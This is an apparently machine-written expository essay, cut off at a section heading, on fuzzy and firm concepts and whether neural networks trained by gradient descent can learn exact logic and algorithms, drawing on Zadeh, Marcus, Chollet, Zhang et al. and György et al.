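# Fuzzy and firm concepts, and whether neural networks can learn exact logic and algorithms

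## What fuzzy and firm concepts are, and what it means to learn a rule exactly

A fuzzy concept, such as "tall", "cooperative" or "heap", applies by degree or has unclear borderline cases. A firm concept has a rule without exceptions that determines whether it applies in every well-formed case. "Even number" is firm because every whole number is either even or not, and people can tell which without a sense of what a typical even number is like.

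Neural networks, the systems behind today's language models and image recognisers, learn from examples through many small numerical adjustments. This suits fuzzy concepts, because a small adjustment can shift a blurred boundary slightly. Logic and algorithms leave less room for error. A method of addition that works for nearly all numbers is still faulty, and one wrong step can invalidate a proof of a thousand steps. Some researchers hold that exact rules need a different kind of learning. Others think that networks can learn such rules and come closer to them as the networks grow. Still others would rely on written steps, external tools, and programs that check the result to provide exactness.

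### Borderline cases and sharp rules

Counting Mary's siblings settles whether she has 11. As Égré (2026) points out in *Vagueness*, it may not settle whether she has many, because "many" doesn't specify a number. A man who is 180 cm tall is a borderline case of "tall". People disagree about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and they sometimes change their own answers when asked again.

The ancient paradox of the heap depends on such cases. If ten thousand grains make a heap, and removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, then removing grains one at a time leaves a single grain that is still a heap. The second premise seems plausible because one grain seems too small a change to matter. In contrast, adding one to a whole number always changes whether it is even. The numbers 17 and 18 are close in size, but only 18 is even, which makes the rule difficult for any learner that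 treats similar things similarly.

*Fuzzy Sets* (1965), by the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh, formalized fuzzy concepts by assigning each object a grade of membership between 0 and 1. In an ordinary set, the grade can only be 0 or 1. For "numbers much greater than 1", Zadeh suggested a grade of 0.01 for the number 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500, admitting that these values were subjective.

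"Firm" has its everyday meaning here. The usual technical opposite of "fuzzy" is "crisp", as when Zadeh (1994), in *Fuzzy Logic*, wrote of replacing crisp sets with fuzzy ones. A firm concept can be hard to apply. Deciding whether a 300-digit number is prime takes a computer, but the answer is fixed before the computer starts. The restriction to well-formed cases only rules out questions such as whether a teapot is an even number. Many ordinary tasks involve both kinds of concept. Whether a scrawl on a cheque is a 1 or a 7 can be borderline, but the digits have a definite sum once a clerk has read them.

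### Degrees, probabilities and fuzzy logic

A grade of membership and a probability are both numbers between 0 and 1, but they measure different things. Scientific American's *What is 'fuzzy logic'?* gives the sentence "President Clinton is young" a degree of 0.8. The president's age is known, and the 0.8 expresses how well the word "young" fits it. An 80% forecast of rain expresses uncertainty about tomorrow's weather, even though people know well enough what rain is.

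Degrees of truth and probabilities also combine differently. In Zadeh's system, the degree of "A and B" is the smaller of the two degrees, the degree of "A or B" is the larger, and the degree of "not A" is 1 minus the degree of A. If Carla is tall to degree 0.7 and rich to degree 0.4, she is tall and rich to degree 0.4, whatever else is true of her. The separate probabilities of two events, however, do not determine the probability that both happen, because the events may depend on each other. *Notes to Fuzzy Logic* (Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera, 2021) gives the example of sunshine tomorrow at noon and rain at midnight. A man who is tall to degree 0.5 is also "tall and not tall" to degree 0.5, whereas the probability that an event both happens and does not happen is 0.

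Degrees of truth are only one way to explain vagueness. Égré traces another to Émile Borel, who in 1907 used probability to turn the sharp step between "not tall" and "tall" into a smooth curve. In Égré's version, the threshold for "tall" is uncertain and varies around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, so a man of 185 cm counts as tall with probability 0.84. On a third theory, "tall" has a sharp boundary that nobody can know. These disputes matter little for exact learning, because all sides accept that "tall" has borderline cases, unlike "even".

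Fuzzy logic is itself firm, because its rules for "and", "or" and "not" return one definite value for any degrees put into them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* describes systems with axioms and a rule of inference, and logicians have proved that the axioms of several of these systems yield exactly the conclusions that the graded meanings support. Zadeh (2008) wrote in *Is there a need for fuzzy logic?* that "Fuzzy logic is not fuzzy". People wrote these exact rules for blurred concepts by hand. Neural networks raise the converse problem of getting exact rules out of a process that works by degrees.

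### How a network computes, and how training changes it

An artificial neural network is a long calculation with real numbers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, then adds up the products and one more number, called the bias. It applies a fixed function to the total and passes the result to other units. In an early design, the perceptron, this function is a step function, which outputs 1 if the total is above 0 and 0 otherwise.

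Such units can do exact logic. In the chapter *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits* of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen describes a perceptron with two inputs, weights of −2 and −2, and a bias of 3. The total is 3 if both inputs are 0, 1 if one of them is 1, and −1 if both are 1. The unit therefore outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1, which makes it a NAND gate. NAND gates suffice to build any logical circuit, including one that adds two bits and produces the carry. The weights do not have to be precise. With weights of −2.1 and −1.9, the unit is still a NAND gate, because its output depends only on whether the total is positive.

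Unfortunately the same swallowing makes the step useless for training. The standard method is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes a network's weights a little in the direction that lowers its error. For every weight, the procedure calculates a slope, meaning the rate at which the error would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. It then applies the rule

new weight = old weight − η × slope,

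where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the move. Suppose that the NAND unit has an error to correct, and consider moving one weight from −2 to −1.99. None of the four outputs changes. The error stays where it was, the slope is 0, and the rule leaves the weight alone. A much bigger move will at some point flip an output all at once, and at the point of flipping there is no slope to calculate. As Nielsen notes, a flip in one unit can also upset the rest of the network in ways that are hard to control.

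Designers get around this with smooth units, often by replacing the step with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1. With the weights of the NAND gate, a sigmoid unit outputs about 0.95 for two zeros, 0.73 for a zero and a one, and 0.27 for two ones. A small change to a weight now changes these outputs slightly, so training has a slope to follow. However, the gate's output is now a matter of degree. If training makes the weights and the bias ten times larger, all four outputs come within 0.0001 of the correct 0s and 1s, but no finite weights make them exactly 0 or 1.

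This is less of a problem than it sounds, because whoever uses the network can round its output, counting anything above 0.5 as 1. After rounding, the sigmoid unit is a perfect NAND gate even with the original weights. The same applies to a network that classifies numbers as even or odd and outputs 0.97 for 18. The 0.97 is a score that is rounded to give an answer, which is either right or wrong. It does not mean that 18 is slightly less than even.

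Smooth units do not remove every difficulty of this kind. Numeroso (*Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks*, 2024) points out that algorithms themselves consist of discrete operations and decisions. Operations such as searching a list for an item or pushing an item onto a stack have no gradient for training to follow, so a network needs some way around this problem to learn them or to use a memory that works by them.

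### What the universal approximation theorem promises

In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, published proofs of the universal approximation theorem, which enthusiasts shorten to "neural networks can compute anything". For any continuous function F on a closed and bounded region of inputs, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, and any margin ε greater than 0, there is a network with a single layer of units between input and output whose result differs from F(x) by less than ε at every x in the region.

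Nielsen explains the reason in a later chapter, *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*. A sigmoid unit with a very large weight behaves almost like a step, and its bias sets where the step falls. Subtracting one such unit from another makes a bump, where the output is raised over one stretch of input and is zero elsewhere. Enough narrow bumps of the right heights can approximate any continuous curve. Nielsen calls the result a lookup table, and the comparison fits because the network has one entry for each small stretch of input and need not contain a rule.

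Approximation is the lesser worry for exact rules, because if the right answers are 0 and 1, rounding removes any error below 0.5. Networks can also compute any true-or-false function of a fixed number of bits exactly. *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024), a set of course notes from the University of Notre Dame, presents this result separately from the approximate results for continuous functions.

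The bounded region is a more serious limit. In the bump construction, the bumps cancel beyond the last stretch, so the output is flat there whatever F does. Other versions of the theorem change the shape of the network but keep this restriction. *Universal Approximation with Deep Narrow Networks* (Kidger and Lyons, 2020) proves one for networks that are narrow and as deep as necessary, again for inputs from a compact (closed and bounded) set. *Noncompact uniform universal approximation* (van Nuland, 2024) extends the theorem to unbounded inputs, but no such extension can cover every rule. One rule it can't cover is whether a whole number is even, when a network of sigmoid units receives the number as a single quantity. As the number grows, each unit's output approaches a constant, and so does their combination, but the right answer keeps alternating.

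If the same network receives the number's decimal digits, one per input, the problem becomes trivial because only the last digit matters. Whether a network can represent a rule for all inputs therefore depends a good deal on how the inputs are encoded and on whether it can reuse the same weights at every position of a longer input.

The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training by gradient descent will find them. Nielsen's example is translation from Chinese into English. Knowing that some network can do this doesn't give us a way to construct that network, or to recognise it if we found it.

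### Two goals for a learner

The difference between being usually right and always right fits into two formulas. Write θ for all the weights and biases of a network together, x for an input, and ℓ(x, θ) for the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer to x is. With a firm rule the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, a paper from Google DeepMind, contrast two quantities, which in simplified notation are

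average loss: A(θ) = E[ℓ(x, θ)], with x drawn from a distribution μ;

worst-case loss: W(θ) = sup ℓ(x, θ), over all well-formed inputs x.

E stands for the average, and μ describes how often each input occurs. "Sup" stands for supremum, which here is the largest value that occurs. (The paper's own formulas also allow for inputs with several acceptable answers.) Under the 0-or-1 loss, A(θ) is the share of inputs that the network gets wrong, and W(θ) is 0 if every answer is right and 1 if any answer is wrong.

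Statistical learning aims for a low A(θ), while exact learning aims for W(θ) = 0. W(θ) is the highest average loss that any distribution could produce, because a distribution could put all its weight on the worst input. A network that has learned a rule exactly will therefore do well on any input, while one with a low average loss will do well if its inputs continue to resemble those drawn from μ. The developers of a general-purpose system seldom know what inputs to expect.

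Training does not lower even A(θ) directly when the loss is 0 or 1. That loss is a step function, and György and colleagues call it notoriously hard to optimise. Developers of language models instead minimise cross-entropy, a smooth loss that grows as the network gives less probability to the right answer. Gradient descent on random examples therefore differs from exact learning in two ways. It lowers an average rather than the worst-case error, and it uses a smooth penalty rather than checking whether each answer is correct.

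György and colleagues credit the idea of exact learning to the computer scientist Dana Angluin and mention an earlier form in E. M. Gold's 1967 work on how people acquire language. In *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988), Angluin studied learners that ask a teacher questions. In one example, the learner has to find out when one poker hand beats another. It can ask about a particular pair of hands (a membership query), or it can propose a complete rule and ask whether it is correct (an equivalence query). If it proposes "the first hand wins if it has two or three cards of equal value", the teacher answers no and gives a counterexample, such as a pair of twos against a pair of jacks. To succeed, the learner must eventually stop and name a rule that agrees with the true one in every case.

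Angluin compared this standard with a weaker one from Leslie Valiant, called "probably approximately correct" learning. The learner sees random examples and must, with high probability, find a rule that is wrong on only a small share of inputs drawn the same way. Suppose the learner has to identify one secret string of bits. If that string never appears in the examples, the learner may guess another string that has not appeared either. After enough examples, both strings are probably rare, so the wrong guess meets Valiant's standard but fails the exact one.

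György and colleagues keep Angluin's standard for success, but the learners in their main results get random examples and ask no questions. They prove that learning a rule exactly in this setting can take an extremely large number of examples.

### An adder that is almost always right

Saying that a network "can add" may mean that it can represent the rule, so that some choice of weights gives the right answer to every sum. It may also mean that training can find such weights. Whether anyone can verify that training has found them is a separate question. Nielsen's NAND gates show that a network can represent the addition of two bits without any training. An imaginary machine shows how much the other two questions can differ.

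The machine adds two decimal numbers place by place. To decide whether a carry arrives at a place, it checks only the k places immediately to the right and ignores any carry from further away. It makes an error when the two digits in each of those k places sum to exactly 9, so that a carry would pass through them all, and a carry does arrive from beyond them. With random digits, 10 of the 100 possible pairs sum to 9, so the first condition has probability 10⁻ᵏ. For the second, 45 of the 100 pairs sum to 10 or more and create a carry, and the 10 that sum to 9 pass on any carry from the right. The probability c of a carry therefore satisfies c = 0.45 + 0.1c, which gives c = 0.5. The machine errs at about 0.5 × 10⁻ᵏ of places.

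With k = 3, that is one place in 2,000. The sum of two 20-digit numbers has up to 21 digits, and the lowest four are always right, which leaves 17 places where an error can begin. For an error to begin at one of them, the place four to its right must create a carry (probability 0.45) and the three places in between must pass it on (probability 0.001). The chance of any error in the sum is about 17 × 0.45 × 0.001, or just under 0.8%, so the machine gets more than 99% of random 20-digit sums right.

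When the machine adds 1 to a number made of twenty 9s, the answer should be a 1 followed by twenty 0s. It writes the last four 0s correctly. At the fifth place, it looks back at three places that each hold 9 + 0. None of these creates a carry by itself, so the machine writes a 9. It does the same for the remaining 9s and ends with sixteen 9s followed by four 0s. It fails on every sum of this form with four or more 9s, so its worst-case loss is 1, even though its average loss is below 0.01.

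A rule like this is a shortcut, meaning that it gives right answers on typical inputs but differs from the true rule on others. Errors are more common with longer numbers. At 1,000 digits the machine with k = 3 gets only about 64% of random sums right, so it would do badly at length generalisation, which means giving right answers on inputs longer than any seen in training. A larger k makes errors rarer and harder to detect. With k = 6 the machine gets about six random 20-digit sums in a million wrong, so a test of 10,000 such sums would most likely find no errors. With k = 20 it is exact for 20-digit numbers, but it still gets twenty-one 9s plus 1 wrong.

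The true rule is hardly more complicated than the shortcut. Working from right to left, an adder only has to store one bit, the carry. The carry becomes 1 after a place where the digits sum to 10 or more, becomes 0 after a sum of 8 or less, and stays the same after a 9. A network that can apply the same few units at each place in turn can represent this rule for numbers of any length. Learning the rule from random sums is harder. In a training set of 1,000 random 20-digit sums, the machine with k = 3 would get about eight wrong, and the machine with k = 6 probably none. When the shortcut gets every training sum right, it has the same error as the rule, so the training error does not push gradient descent toward the rule.

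The same applies to rules other than addition. György and colleagues compare two rules about a pair of binary numbers, "the first is larger" and "the first is at least as large". These differ only when the numbers are equal, which happens about once in 10¹⁵ pairs of random 50-bit numbers. A network could therefore learn the wrong rule and still pass a random test.

There are 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, and a computer that checked a billion sums a second would need more than 10²³ years to test them all. The practical substitute is to test random examples, which gives a weaker guarantee. Angluin showed that if random examples replace the teacher who answers equivalence queries, a method that learned exactly becomes one that is probably approximately correct. Someone who suspects a limited carry can find this machine's fault immediately by trying a row of 9s, but that works because the fault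 is easy to guess. To establish that a network has no such fault anywhere, a person would have to understand how it computes the answer and prove that the method is sound.

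## The view that training by gradients yields approximations, so exactness needs another kind of learning

The imaginary adder fails on a row of 9s even if it made no errors in training. Some researchers regard such failures as the normal result of gradient descent. They think training on examples teaches a network to approximate the rule where examples are common, and that more examples or units improve the approximation but never produce the rule itself. As a remedy, Jerry Fodor, Zenon Pylyshyn and Gary Marcus have argued for symbols, François Chollet for a search over programs, and György and colleagues for training that aims at exactness from the start.

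### Symbols and variables

The argument is older than today's networks. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Fodor and the cognitive scientist Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, which explains the mind as a network of simple connected units. Their main evidence was what they called systematicity, meaning that human abilities come in related groups. For example, nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". They argued that systematicity follows if the mind builds both thoughts from the same parts, but is left unexplained if each thought is a separate state of a network.

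Fodor and Pylyshyn compared the network account to learning a language from a phrase book. A tourist can memorise the sentence for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and still be unable to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Some connectionists had proposed that a network could represent a sentence as a set of active features, such as "John is the agent" and "Mary is the patient". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would then have the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific features, such as "John is the agent of a loving of Mary", remove the ambiguity, but then the network needs about as many features as the language has sentences.

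They also objected to how networks learn. A conventional program infers A from "A and B" by a rule that covers every sentence of that form. A network learns the inference because "A and B" and A occurred together in training, so the strength of the link depends on how often they did, even though the inference is valid regardless of frequency.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can follow rules by implementing a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. They argued that the program then explains the systematicity and the network is only the hardware. Their argument leaves open whether training could produce the program.

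Marcus, a psychologist, made this a question about what networks learn. People who hear "if glork then frum", and then "glork", can infer "frum" without having met either word before. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking eliminative connectionism*, argued that the networks popular at the time could not extend such universal rules outside their "training space", roughly the range of feature values that occur in training. In his best-known example, the learner sees even binary numbers paired with themselves, such as 1010 with 1010, so the last digit is always 0. The learner must then decide what to pair with 1111. Marcus (2003) reports in *The Algebraic Mind* that the people he asked answered 1111. He pointed out that the rule "copy the first three digits and write 0" fits the examples equally well.

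An ordinary network tends to answer 1110 because of how gradient descent changes its weights. Suppose each digit has its own input unit and output unit. The slope for a weight leading from an input is that input's value times an error term. The last input is 0 in every training example, so the slope for any weight leading from it is always 0, and that weight keeps its random starting value. Training also teaches the last output unit to produce 0 every time. The network may have learned to copy the other three digits perfectly, but it stores that knowledge in other weights.

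*How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) explains that this result depends on the standard encoding, which spreads one variable over many units. If the network used the same weight for all four digits, learning to copy the first three would also teach it to copy the fourth. A reply to Marcus, *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021), adds that the task is easy for people because they notice at once that the input and output match. If an arbitrary code linked the two, people would also find it much harder to deal with a symbol they had not seen. People therefore come to the task expecting to copy, whereas a network with separate weights for each digit has no bias towards copying.

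In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus argued that machine learning lacked four things found in virtually every computer program: variables, instances, bindings that tie a variable to an instance, and operations over variables. A programmer who writes "x + y" has defined the sum for all numbers without looking at any data, whereas machine learning typically fits a curve to examples. Marcus called symbolic operations over variables the only known way to generalize beyond the examples, though only a partial solution.

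### Similarity and structure

Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, made a geometric version of the argument in a 2017 essay, *The limitations of deep learning*. He described a network as a chain of simple, continuous transformations that map one space onto another, like uncrumpling a paper ball. Learning such a map takes a dense sample of inputs and outputs, and the map soon stops making sense for inputs unlike those in the sample. He concluded that anything requiring reasoning was out of reach, however much data the developers had. One of his examples was a model that reads a product manager's description of some software and writes the code. Language models now do this routinely, so his forecast was wrong, and the continuity of the map was not enough to show that the task was impossible.

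In the current edition of his book *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet keeps the geometry but now distinguishes two ways of forming abstractions. Value-centric abstraction compares things by similarity. Someone who has seen many beetles groups those that look alike, averages each group into a prototype, and classifies the next beetle by the nearest prototype. Program-centric abstraction looks for structure that matches exactly. A programmer may notice that two functions do the same job on different data and replace them with one general function, without considering how similar they look. Chollet describes comparison by similarity as fast, approximate and dependent on a lot of experience, and structural matching as slow, exact and able to work from only two instances. He thinks deep learning is very good at value-centric abstraction and has basically no ability to produce the program-centric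 kind.

He gives sorting as an example. A network can learn to sort five numbers, but he expects it to need a massive amount of data, to still make occasional mistakes, and to need complete retraining for lists of ten. A few lines of Python can sort a list of any length. He makes a similar point about addition, saying that a transformer (the network design behind today's large language models) reaches very high accuracy but never 100%. He presents these as familiar facts, not as experimental results.

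Chollet acknowledges that the two kinds of abstraction lie on a spectrum. A polynomial with enough coefficients can pass through any finite set of points, so a continuous function can reproduce a discrete program on any finite set of inputs. Conversely, computers approximate continuous quantities with 1s and 0s. His claim is about which method suits which problem, and for exact rules he recommends program synthesis, which searches through combinations of basic operations for a small program that matches the given examples. This works with very little data, but the number of possible programs grows so quickly with their length that at present the search finds only very short ones. He suggests using neural networks to guide the search, much as a programmer's intuition rules out most of the programs that could be written.

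Chollet's main evidence that size alone doesn't help comes from ARC-AGI, his set of visual puzzles that each require working out a new rule from three or four examples. By his account, language models grew about 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, but without extra computation at test time, their scores rose only from 0% to around 10%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at about $200 a puzzle, and 88% at over $20,000. Chollet counts o3 as a system that adapts while it works on a puzzle, as his theory requires. However, o3 is itself a language model trained by gradient descent, so the result shows that such training can produce much of the missing ability when the model reasons at length before answering.

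### A network that could have reasoned exactly

Chollet's illustrations do not show whether a network lacks the capacity for a rule or fails to find it in training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) separated these two possibilities in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, using simple logic puzzles. Each puzzle has facts such as "Alice is smart", rules such as "if smart and cautious, then sad", and a question about whether another fact follows. Forward chaining always solves these puzzles. It applies every rule whose conditions are already known to hold, adds the conclusions to the list of facts, and repeats until no new facts appear.

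They first proved that BERT, an early transformer language model, can do this. They set its weights by hand so that one layer reads the puzzle and each later layer performs one round of forward chaining. A model with n layers solves every puzzle that needs at most n − 2 steps of reasoning. They also built the network, and it solved puzzles of up to ten steps with 100% accuracy.

Then they trained ordinary BERT models on hundreds of thousands of puzzles, which they generated in two ways. The rule-first method draws facts and rules at random and works out what follows. The label-first method decides at random which statements are true and then draws facts and rules that agree with those choices. Each method can produce any puzzle in the set, and the correct procedure is the same for both. The table gives the accuracy in percent, and guessing would score about 50.

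| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 96.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 54.2 | 69.2 |

A model trained on both kinds of puzzle did well on both, but its accuracy at six steps fell to 55.2% on a slightly altered version of the label-first puzzles that had more alternative proofs.

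The models had picked up statistical clues. Adding a rule to a puzzle can never make a provable statement unprovable, so the answer is more often "true" for puzzles with more rules. In the rule-first set, the answer was "true" for about 50% of puzzles with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80. When Zhang and colleagues rebalanced the training set to remove this clue for puzzles with up to 80 rules, accuracy on six-step label-first puzzles rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. They had to generate ten times as many puzzles to get a balanced set of the original size. Other clues remained, such as the number of facts and the average length of the rules, and removing several clues at once is harder. For one combination of three, they would have had to generate at least 55 times as many puzzles.

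### Two rules that the examples do not separate

György and colleagues prove that part of the difficulty applies to any learner, not just neural networks. Suppose a learner must identify the correct rule from a set of candidates, using training inputs drawn from some distribution. Let p be the probability that the two candidates that disagree least often give different outputs on a random input from that distribution. With fewer than 1/(2p) training examples, for any learner there is a candidate that it fails to identify with probability 1/4 or more.

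The proof is short. Call the two closest candidates h and h′. The probability that n random examples include no input on which they disagree is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 1 − np,

which is more than 1/2 if n is less than 1/(2p). When this happens, the training data are the same whether the true rule is h or h′. The learner therefore names the same rule in both cases, and in one of them it is wrong. The probabilities of failing on h and of failing on h′ must add up to at least 1/2, so one of them is at least 1/4.

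Their main example is the pair of rules from the previous section, "the first number is at least as large" and "the first number is larger", which disagree only on ties. Two random m-bit numbers tie with probability p = 2⁻ᵐ. If m = 20, p is 1 in 1,048,576 and the threshold 1/(2p) is 524,288 examples. With that many random pairs, there is a 61% chance that none of them is a tie, in which case the learner can only guess which rule is correct. It takes about 4.8 million examples to bring this chance below 1%. Each additional bit doubles both example counts, so 50-bit numbers have a threshold of more than 500 trillion examples.

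A single perceptron can represent either rule. It can give the bits of the first number the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 524,288, and the bits of the second number the same weights with minus signs. Its total is then the difference between the numbers plus the bias. With a bias of 0.5 it computes "at least as large", and with −0.5 it computes "larger".

The wrong rule fails on only one random pair in a million, but it may fail more often in practice. When a till checks whether a customer's balance is at least as large as the price, the two will be exactly equal much more often than once in a million checks.

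### Why an unbiased network cannot simply prefer the right rule

The theorem guarantees failure on only one of the two rules, so a learner that always assumes "at least as large" would get that rule right without any examples. György and colleagues close this loophole for learners with certain symmetries. A learner has label symmetry if swapping "yes" and "no" throughout the training data swaps them in its predictions, and variable symmetry if the order of the input bits doesn't affect its learning. Fully connected networks have both when training starts from suitable random weights.

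These symmetries turn one rule into the other. Swapping the two numbers changes "the first is at least as large" to "the second is at least as large", and swapping "yes" and "no" then gives "the first is larger". A network with both symmetries is therefore equally likely to fail on either rule. Since it fails on one of them at least a quarter of the time, it must fail on each at least that often. With 20-bit numbers, this holds for any training set of fewer than 524,288 random pairs.

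Transformers lack variable symmetry because they treat positions differently, but at the start of training they treat all input symbols alike. Exchanging 0 and 1 in the input reverses the order of the numbers. If we also exchange the answers, "at least as large" again becomes "larger". The same bound therefore applies to a transformer that starts from random weights and learns only from labelled pairs. But a language model that has already been trained on a lot of text no longer treats 0 and 1, or "yes" and "no", alike. A user can also tell it that ties count as "yes", which the theorem does not allow for.

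### Training that moves away from an exact solution

Even if a network reaches the exact rule, further training may move it away. Guy Van den Broeck, one of Zhang's co-authors, started a network at weights that carry out the correct reasoning procedure and then trained it on examples. In the slides of a 2024 talk, *Symbolic Reasoning for Large Language Models*, he reported that gradient descent "will un-learn the algorithm". He described this in the slides as a preview, without figures, and added that his group did not understand what was going on.

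A small calculation illustrates the explanation György and colleagues suggest. A sigmoid unit receives the difference D between two whole numbers and should output 1 if the first is at least as large as the second, and 0 otherwise. With a weight of 1 and a bias of 0.5, its total is D + 0.5, which is positive exactly when D is 0 or more, so its rounded output is always right. Suppose the unit is then trained with cross-entropy on two examples, D = 3 (target 1) and D = −1 (target 0), adding their slopes and setting η to 1. It already gets both right after rounding, but its outputs are about 0.97 and 0.38, so the slopes are not zero. The first update lowers the bias from 0.5 to 0.15, and the second lowers it to −0.05. The loss on the training examples has fallen, but the unit's rounded output is now wrong when the two numbers are equal.

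For a classifier like this one, gradient descent on cross-entropy eventually moves the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, producing the maximum-margin classifier. In the small case the boundary ends up at D = 1, halfway between −1 and 3, although it should be between −1 and 0. György and colleagues believe that Van den Broeck's network would have kept its solution under the 0-or-1 loss, which is already zero for an exact rule but gives gradient descent no slope to follow. They offer the maximum-margin result as an analogy, and nobody has shown that the same thing happened inside his network.

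Training can also approach the maximum margin very slowly. As the outputs get closer to 0 and 1, the gradients shrink, so each update changes the weights less. When György and colleagues simulated the number-comparison task on small training sets that were certain to lead to the exact rule eventually, they had to plot training time on an exponential scale. They suggest that larger steps might fix this, but leave open whether they would work for large language models.

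### Choosing the examples

Those small training sets are also their most encouraging result. For the sigmoid unit, the two examples D = 0 (yes) and D = −1 (no) are enough, because the boundary then settles at −0.5. György and colleagues prove more generally that whenever a linear classifier on d input bits is the correct rule, some set of at most 2d + 2 examples makes the maximum-margin classifier equal to it. Two 20-bit numbers have 40 bits in total, so 82 well-chosen examples are enough, out of about a trillion possible pairs.

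The teacher has to know the rule to choose the examples, which is no obstacle in arithmetic or logic, where people know exactly what a correct answer is. A bigger problem is that the examples must also suit the learner. György and colleagues expect that a network with several layers would do very poorly if trained on the same 82 examples, because too many other rules would fit so little data. More powerful learners need larger sets, and finding the smallest one may not be feasible. A language model is among the most general learners, and its developers control only part of its training data, since it also has to learn the language in which people state the problems.

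Their other proposals are less specific. Developers could build suitable constraints into the network, search for inputs on which it fails and train on those, or let it choose its own training examples. They could also train it to write out its reasoning, which in the paper's experiment on logic puzzles made it nearly perfect but not exact. György and colleagues concede that the usual practice of testing models and adding data wherever they fail might eventually produce a good teaching set. But they argue that aiming for exactness would speed this up, and that even rare mistakes are unacceptable where one could be catastrophic.

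### Data and built-in preferences

The lower bounds hold for every learner that gets random examples, including a person and Chollet's program search. If a million pairs of numbers included no ties, a program search would find one program that uses ≥ and another that uses >, and both would be equally short and fit the data equally well. György and colleagues describe their result on symmetry as a mathematical version of one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's main arguments, but stress that it applies to any symmetric learner. The theorems are therefore not evidence that continuous weights prevent exactness.

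Exactness depends on the examples and on which rules the learner favours when the examples fit more than one. If a tenth of the training pairs are ties, a sample of 44 has less than a 1% chance of containing none. Marcus's copying task is an extreme version of the same problem, because training never includes the inputs that would separate copying from the other rule, and people get it "right" because they expect copying.

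Program search has a useful preference for short programs. This would probably help with the adder from the previous section, though it would not help with ties. Ordinary carrying needs no limit on how far a carry can travel, while a version that looks back exactly six places must have that limit written into it, so a search that tries shorter programs first would probably find ordinary carrying sooner. A similar preference can be built into a network by making it use the same weights at every place.

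The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is better evidence about networks in particular. Their rule-first model got 4.5% of six-step puzzles wrong even on the kind of puzzles it had trained on, where the correct procedure would have given a lower error than the statistical clues. BERT had the capacity for that procedure, but training did not produce it. This supports the claim that gradient descent can miss an exact rule that the data favour, though only for one fairly small model that had to answer in a single pass, without generating intermediate steps.

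These authors rely on failures of large language models from 2023 to 2025. György and colleagues cite, among others, a study in which GPT-4 solved 0.6% of a set of travel-planning problems. Chollet recalls that for some months after its release, ChatGPT said that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. György and colleagues say that newer models often fix the reported problems, but they doubt that the improvement is fundamental. Their theorems do not depend on whether current models make these mistakes.

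### Whether universal rules take infinitely many examples

Walid Saba, an AI researcher writing in Communications of the ACM, makes the stronger claim that no system can learn universal facts from data. One such fact is that "larger than" is transitive (if x is larger than y and y is larger than z, then x is larger than z). Saba says that people learn skills, such as playing the guitar, from experience and to different degrees, whereas everyone who knows a universal fact knows the same thing with the same certainty. He argues that people could learn such a fact from data only if they all had every possible experience. He adds that, according to learning theory, learning with zero error takes an infinite number of examples.

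The first argument fails because different experiences can lead to the same rule. Two learners deciding between "larger" and "at least as large" may see different ties and still reach the same conclusion. The appeal to learning theory is also too strong. The familiar formulas require ever more examples as the permitted error approaches zero, but they are guarantees that cover all distributions, including those in which the decisive inputs are extremely rare. If the list of candidate rules is finite, a finite number of examples can always eliminate the wrong ones. The 82 examples for comparing 20-bit numbers give zero error on all trillion pairs.

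Saba's case is stronger when the inputs are unlimited, as with whole numbers of any length. Infinitely many rules then agree with any finite set of examples, so the learner also needs a preference among rules to single out the true one. If it tries programs in order of length, only finitely many come before the first correct one, and each of those gives a wrong answer on some input. One example that each program gets wrong is enough to rule them all out. The learner still could not tell from the examples that it had finished, because the next one might contradict its rule.

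A preference can also be built into a network's structure. Suppose a network estimates each object's size as a single number, and calls x larger than y if x's number is greater. It may be wrong about whether a particular box is larger than a particular suitcase, but its judgements will be transitive for all objects, including ones it has never seen, whatever its weights are. Saba could reply that the rule came from the designer, not the data. That would fit his belief that people have such knowledge in their genes, but it would also mean that a neural network can obey a universal rule without the symbolic structures he considers necessary.

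## The view that networks can learn exact rules and that scale brings them closer

A network that ranks objects by estimated size obeys transitivity because its designer built it to. Many researchers think that ordinary training can also produce exact rules, and some expect this to happen more often as models grow. These beliefs are separate, because a network may be able to learn a rule exactly from the right examples even if today's language models never learn exact rules by being made larger.

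### Learned symbols

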